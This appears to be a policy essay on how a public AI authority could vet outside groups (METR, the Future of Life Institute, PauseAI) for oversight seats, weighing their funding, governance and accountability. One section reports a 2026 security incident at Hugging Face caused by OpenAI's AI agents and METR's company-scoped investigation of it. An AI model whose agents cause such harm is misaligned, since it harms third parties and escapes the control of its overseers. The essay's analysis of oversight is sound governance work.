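The terms should become stricter as the seat becomes more powerful. A group that only gives evidence can't do much harm, and strict terms would silence people the authority ought to hear. The terms need to be much stricter for a group that can take a company to court. In the table, each level keeps the terms of the levels listed above it unless it replaces them.

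| What the group may do | Terms that begin at this level |
|---|---|
| Give evidence | Say in what capacity it speaks and who paid for the submission |
| Advise, using public information | Publish donors of 5% or more and their known holdings in AI companies; publish its advice; serve a fixed term of four years |
| Read confidential test results | Show all donors to an independent auditor; recusal, with a deputy from a differently funded group; complaints to an outside ombudsman; independent review after two years; removal by a tribunal |
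| Join negotiations with companies | No more than one third of income from any donor, or from all donors with a stake in a company under oversight; reasons and dissents published within six months; a citizens' panel able to force a second decision; open competition for the next term |
| Sue, prosecute or block a decision | Both caps fall to one fifth; a second group, with different donors, holds the same power; an objection by the panel suspends action until the group replies, except in an emergency |

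The table leaves out member votes because some good applicants, including most model evaluators, have no members. From the second level upward, a group that has members and claims to speak for them should have them elect its leaders.

An authority could reasonably choose different percentages. It matters more that the authority sets them before it knows who will apply, because otherwise it would be tempted to set a cap just above the largest grant of a group it favours. A group that exceeds a cap could have two years to comply and serve at the level below in the meantime. The group with $6 million from one donor and $2 million from everyone else could then read confidential test results straight away while it looked for other money, but it couldn't yet join negotiations.

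Penalties should also vary in severity. If the tribunal's only penalty is removal, it will usually take no action, because removal is too drastic for a late report or an undeclared friendship. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and become tougher when a company doesn't respond, and the same approach suits seat-holders. A first lapse could bring a published warning, and a second could suspend the group's access to confidential papers, with the deputy taking its place. Concealing a major donor or leaking a company's secrets for gain should lead straight to removal and a ban on competing for the next term.

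## Three organisations assessed step by step

To set sensible terms, an authority must know who runs an applicant, who funds it and who could dismiss its leaders. METR, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI disclose some of this in their filings and on their websites. METR is an evaluator, the Future of Life Institute is a campaigning institute and PauseAI is a volunteer movement, so a weakness that disqualifies one from a seat may hardly matter for another.

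### METR's people and money

METR says it publishes evidence on whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents, so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. It doesn't claim to speak for the public or for people not yet born.

METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides leaders and policy staff. Nobody seems to have published their nationalities or class backgrounds. Their backgrounds may have influenced METR's decision to concentrate on loss of control, although more of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. METR also devised an early version of the safety policies that many developers have since adopted, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. When METR reviews those developers, it is partly judging a system it helped to invent, so an outsider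 might see the system's faults sooner.

METR received $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page in ProPublica's database of tax filings. Donations made up 99.7% of the income, but the page doesn't break them down by donor. The largest grant on record is about $17 million, which METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that October. The grant exceeds METR's income for the year, so METR must have recorded part of it in other years. If METR recorded a quarter of the grant in 2024, that portion made up 31% of the year's income, and if it recorded half, 62%. An authority that capped each donor at a third of income couldn't tell from these figures whether METR complied.

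METR takes no money from AI companies, and METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. The rule seems to have become stricter. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR could also loosen the rule, so the authority should write it into the terms of a seat.

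The rule doesn't obviously cover investors. METR's list of supporters includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR may get only a small share of its income this way, but it also evaluates Anthropic's models. Outsiders can't be sure they see everything, because METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sorts information, including information about funding and relationships with AI companies, into six levels of confidentiality.

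METR gets some of its money from governments. Britain's AI Security Institute funds it, and the European AI Office pays it for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks. Neither payment gives METR a reason to favour a company, but METR would find it harder to scrutinise a regulator that was also its client.

### On whose authority METR inspected OpenAI

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents caused a serious security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days in OpenAI's offices examining the incident. The first visit, at the end of July, lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about its data.

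METR's authority to inspect OpenAI therefore came from OpenAI, which also set the dates that METR could examine. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training and a later breach of OpenAI's systems. It also did not assess whether OpenAI had investigated properly or planned the right repairs. A public inspector would probably have wanted to ask about the repairs first.

METR reported privately to OpenAI before publishing anything. Under their agreement, METR could always describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published version. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed some of its emphasis and tone in response.

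The agreement did include one useful safeguard, a statement on the first page that tells readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the report doesn't mention. METR wrote that OpenAI hadn't. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding an important finding, readers would at least have known that something was missing.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000, equal to nearly 5% of its 2024 spending. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read and could hardly have done so without help from such models, though they could have paid for it with money from elsewhere.

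A footnote in the report is more revealing than the accounts. In it, METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its conduct might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this.

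METR can disclose more than it could during its first evaluations. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says nobody should think of its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. METR did that work under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. By August 2026 it could publish them, subject to OpenAI's redactions.

A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested legally requiring companies to accept investigators after severe incidents. METR's own position is milder. The Decoder's *After Hugging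 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation.

A voluntary inspection could displace a compulsory one if legislators decided that METR had already done the job. There's no sign that this happened. According to METR's *Updates* page, its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident on 30 September. This gave METR's evidence to people voters can remove from office, but only after OpenAI had set the inspection's scope.

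### The Future of Life Institute and Vitalik Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute claims a broader mission than METR. GRAIL, a Purdue University research group that the institute has funded, describes that mission in its page *Future of Life Institute* as steering powerful technologies away from extreme risks and "towards benefiting life". To do this, the institute has to decide what would be good for everybody, and "life" needn't mean only human life.

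The Future of Life Institute's five directors decide its policy positions together with its staff, according to its *Finances* page. The filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* list the same five people in 2014 and 2024: Max Tegmark, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Jaan Tallinn. Aguirre is also the institute's executive director. In 2025 the institute paid one board member $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Boards often include paid staff, but this means that two of the five people who supervise the institute also earn a living from it. It's unclear whether anyone outside the board can remove them.

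From 2014 to 2020 the institute received a total of $13.5 million in donations. In 2021 it recorded $670.5 million, about 50 times as much. Nearly all of this seems to have come from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave the institute a large amount of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu. The institute then recorded losses of about $214 million on selling assets in 2021 and 2022, which would leave about $457 million. That roughly fits the $500 million given in *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX.

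The institute calls the gift "unconditional" and says it helps to guarantee its independence. BingX reports that in 2026 Buterin, the largest donor in the institute's history, said he was no longer closely aligned with it, had expected it to raise no more than $10–25 million from the tokens, and disliked its move towards cultural and political advocacy on AI. Ergin, in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Concerns Over FLI’s Shift In Strategy*, adds that Buterin preferred open-source defensive technology. Both reports come from the cryptocurrency press, but they agree that he objects to the institute's current work. The institute has continued that work despite his objections, which is consistent with its claim to independence.

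That's good evidence that Buterin doesn't control the institute. But his lack of power over it also means that he can't hold it to account, and neither can the people it hopes to protect.

The money now reaches the institute indirectly. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* shows that it granted $372.7 million to other charities in 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which an outside auditor checked, report income of $45.4 million, 99% of it from one donor. A note on related organisations shows grants of $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a nonprofit that has Aguirre on its board. (It is not Lightcone Commons, the fund that opened in 2026.)

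The accounts don't show whose money Lightcone holds. It is probably Buterin's, because the Future of Life Institute began 2025 with only $5.1 million of its own and says that funds working as an endowment covered its spending that year. Someone who read only the website could easily miss this. For 2024, the *Finances* page lists $85,000 of income from individual and new donors, while the tax filing shows $21.1 million in contributions. Both figures may be correct if the website counts transfers from the endowment as savings, but an authority should rely on the filing.

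Without Lightcone, the institute would struggle. It spent $46.2 million in 2025 and ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, enough to last about 34 days at the same rate, or about 80 days if it stopped making grants. Whoever can outvote Aguirre on Lightcone's board therefore has more power over the institute than Buterin does.

The institute refuses money from big technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It says its donors don't influence its positions, except for Tallinn, who is also a director. Tallinn's Anthropic shares would require him to stay out of any decision about that company, but they don't seem to have softened the institute's campaigns.

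It also funds other charities, and these grants made up 58% of its spending in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) page announces $200,000 for the American pause campaign. If the institute and one of its grantees competed for the same seat, the grantee would have a reason to avoid criticising the institute. An authority that wants contestability should ask for the full list of grants before it counts the institute's rivals.

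### What a signature on the superintelligence statement authorises

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and until the public strongly supports building it. Scientists, public figures and many other people signed the statement.

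The institute may fairly tell an authority that these people back the ban, and name them. Their support also shows that the demand extends well beyond the institute's five directors. But each person signed a text that was already written and contained nothing about appointing anyone to negotiate.

Suppose the institute held a seat, and a company offered to limit a new system to medical research in exchange for permission to train it. A signatory who fears extinction might accept the limit if inspectors could enforce it. Another might have signed because they believe no company should own such a machine, and would reject the offer. The institute would have to disappoint one of them, and their signatures give it no basis for choosing which. The signatories couldn't vote on the offer. They could withdraw their names or complain in public, which is the kind of exit Montanaro describes, but only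 if they heard about the offer in time.

More signatures wouldn't change this much. A million signatures would come from 0.0125% of the world's population, and from people who chose to sign, so they couldn't show what everyone else thinks. The statement reflects this difficulty by making public support a condition for lifting the ban. An institute that had campaigned for the ban would be a poor judge of whether that condition had been met, so an authority would do better to use independent polls or a citizens' panel.

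### What PauseAI's volunteers can decide

PauseAI's *About Us* page says Joep Meindertsma founded the movement in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold. The page now lists leaders of groups in 13 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Serbia. In its March 2026 charter, PauseAI (2026) calls itself an "international citizens’ movement" and asks for a pause on the most powerful AI until binding international safety standards are in place. It objects to a handful of developers deciding these matters in private.

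Local volunteers choose which protests to join and what work to do, and PauseAI expects national groups to adapt the strategy to their own countries, according to its *National groups* page. A new group needs approval before it can use the movement's resources or appear on its website. That's normal for an organisation with a reputation to protect, but it lets existing leaders decide who joins the federation.

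Volunteers have much less say over the movement as a whole. An Executive Team of three paid leaders makes PauseAI's decisions on strategy and resources, and a board approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes. An invitation-only Advisory Council of experienced volunteers meets monthly. Its members can argue with the executives but are supposed to respect a decision once it is made. None of these arrangements lets ordinary volunteers elect a leader or reverse a policy.

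PauseAI's legal form may help to explain this. Its *Legal Information* page shows that the body behind the global organisation is a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation. Under Dutch law a foundation has no members, unlike an association, whose members meet and vote. The founders seem to have chosen this form for practical reasons, since the early discussion *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI* mentions tax exemption and that one of them lived in the Netherlands. The foundation's own rules could still give volunteers a vote, so the authority needs to read its statutes and find out who appoints the three unpaid board members.

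National groups may have their own legal entities, which should make them harder to control. But the global body pays the directors of important chapters. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* quoted the British group as saying that global funding would last until the end of June 2026 and that it had no funding after that. A group in that position can design its own leaflets, but would take a risk by opposing headquarters on something important.

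PauseAI planned to publish its first annual report by the end of June 2026. Without it, an authority can't work out PauseAI's income or the share that comes from its largest donor. In a post appealing for funds, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's global chief executive, call building a social movement a "core intervention" for the existential AI safety community and argue that supporting PauseAI is one of the best-value ways to reduce AI risk. So PauseAI is at least partly seeking money from the same community as more professional safety organisations. The post also treats public participation as a way to make regulation succeed. That isn't dishonest, but a movement that settles its aim before anyone joins can't find out what the wider public would have chosen.

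An authority also has to check which PauseAI organisation is applying. The post by da Rui and Fournes describes PauseAI US, which received the $200,000, as a separate entity with different leaders and a different approach, although the *About Us* page lists it among the national chapters. An agreement with the Dutch foundation might not bind PauseAI US.

Public support for PauseAI's position in polls depends on whether respondents can choose slower development as well as a pause. Its claim on behalf of future generations is fairly modest because they could end a pause, though any delay to new medicines would harm people alive today. There is no obvious case of PauseAI taking someone else's place in a meeting, since it has usually been outside, as it was at Bletchley Park.

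### The results side by side

In the table, "undated" describes a web page that gives no date, and "not found" means that public sources didn't settle the point.

| | METR | Future of Life Institute | PauseAI Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it claims | To publish evidence on AI risk: METR, undated | To steer technology towards benefiting life: GRAIL, undated | To be a citizens' movement: PauseAI, March 2026 |
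| Who governs it | Officers and at least one unpaid director: ProPublica, 2024 | Five directors: ProPublica, 2024 | Three board members: PauseAI, 2026; three executives: PauseAI, 2026 |
| Who can remove them | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Size | 32 technical and operations staff: METR, undated | Payroll of $5.0m, headcount not found: Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Groups in 13 countries: PauseAI, undated; dated count of volunteers not found |
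| Voting members | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Social background of staff | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Latest annual income | $13.6m: ProPublica, 2024 | $45.4m: Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Not found |
| Largest donor's share | Not found | 99%: Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Not found |
| Company money | Refused, but accepts free use of models: METR, undated | Refused from big technology and AI companies: Future of Life Institute, undated | Rule not found |
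| Main position | Outside investigation of serious incidents: The Decoder, 2026 | Ban on superintelligence, with conditions for lifting it: its own statement, October 2025 | Pause until binding standards exist: PauseAI, March 2026 |
| Outside body that can overrule it | Not found; OpenAI could redact one report: METR, August 2026 | Not found | Not found |

If an authority gives each row a mark and adds them up, high marks on some checks can hide a failure on another. Suppose one imaginary applicant scores 5 out of 5 on five checks and 0 on whether anyone can remove it, while another scores 4 on all six. The first would win by 25 to 24, and nobody could dismiss it if it misused its power, however good its accounts or varied its staff.

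A strength can make up for a weakness only if both affect the same part of a decision. A citizens' panel can partly correct for a narrow staff, since both affect whose experience is considered. METR's skill can't correct for an unknown donor in the same way, because a skilled evaluator who wanted to please that donor would be harder to catch. Some failures also don't matter for some seats. METR doesn't need members to measure what a model can do, but an applicant that says it represents its members does need them.

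### Which seat each could hold

METR could properly serve as a technical adviser with access to confidential test results. It already does similar work by invitation, and a seat would give it the legal right of access that it lacked at OpenAI. It shouldn't decide how much risk the public ought to accept, because it has no link to the public that would justify that role. This assessment depends on how much of METR's income comes from investors in AI companies, which isn't known. If an auditor found that Anthropic's investors supplied a large part of it, METR would have to leave Anthropic's cases to someone else, and the authority might prefer a different adviser altogether.

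The Future of Life Institute could take part as an advocate, giving evidence and arguing for its proposals in public. It does not yet qualify for a seat in negotiations. If no donor could supply more than a third of its income, it could keep only about $94,000 of Lightcone's $45.2 million unless it found other money. That limit might be too harsh if Lightcone is in effect the institute's own savings. This assessment lacks information about who controls Lightcone and what it invests in. An endowment with independent trustees and no AI shares would remove much of the financial objection, and the institute could then become an adviser on public information. The authority would still need a way to dismiss it before giving it any more power.

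PauseAI could also be an advocate, and of the three it has the best prospect of becoming a representative of its members. It can't claim to be one yet, because its published rules give volunteers no vote on who speaks for them. That assessment could change if the Dutch foundation's statutes turn out to let the chapters choose the board. Otherwise, PauseAI could become a representative by holding an election, with a register of eligible voters and published accounts showing who pays the candidates. Its elected leaders could then speak for perhaps several thousand people, and the authority could weigh that claim alongside a trade union's.
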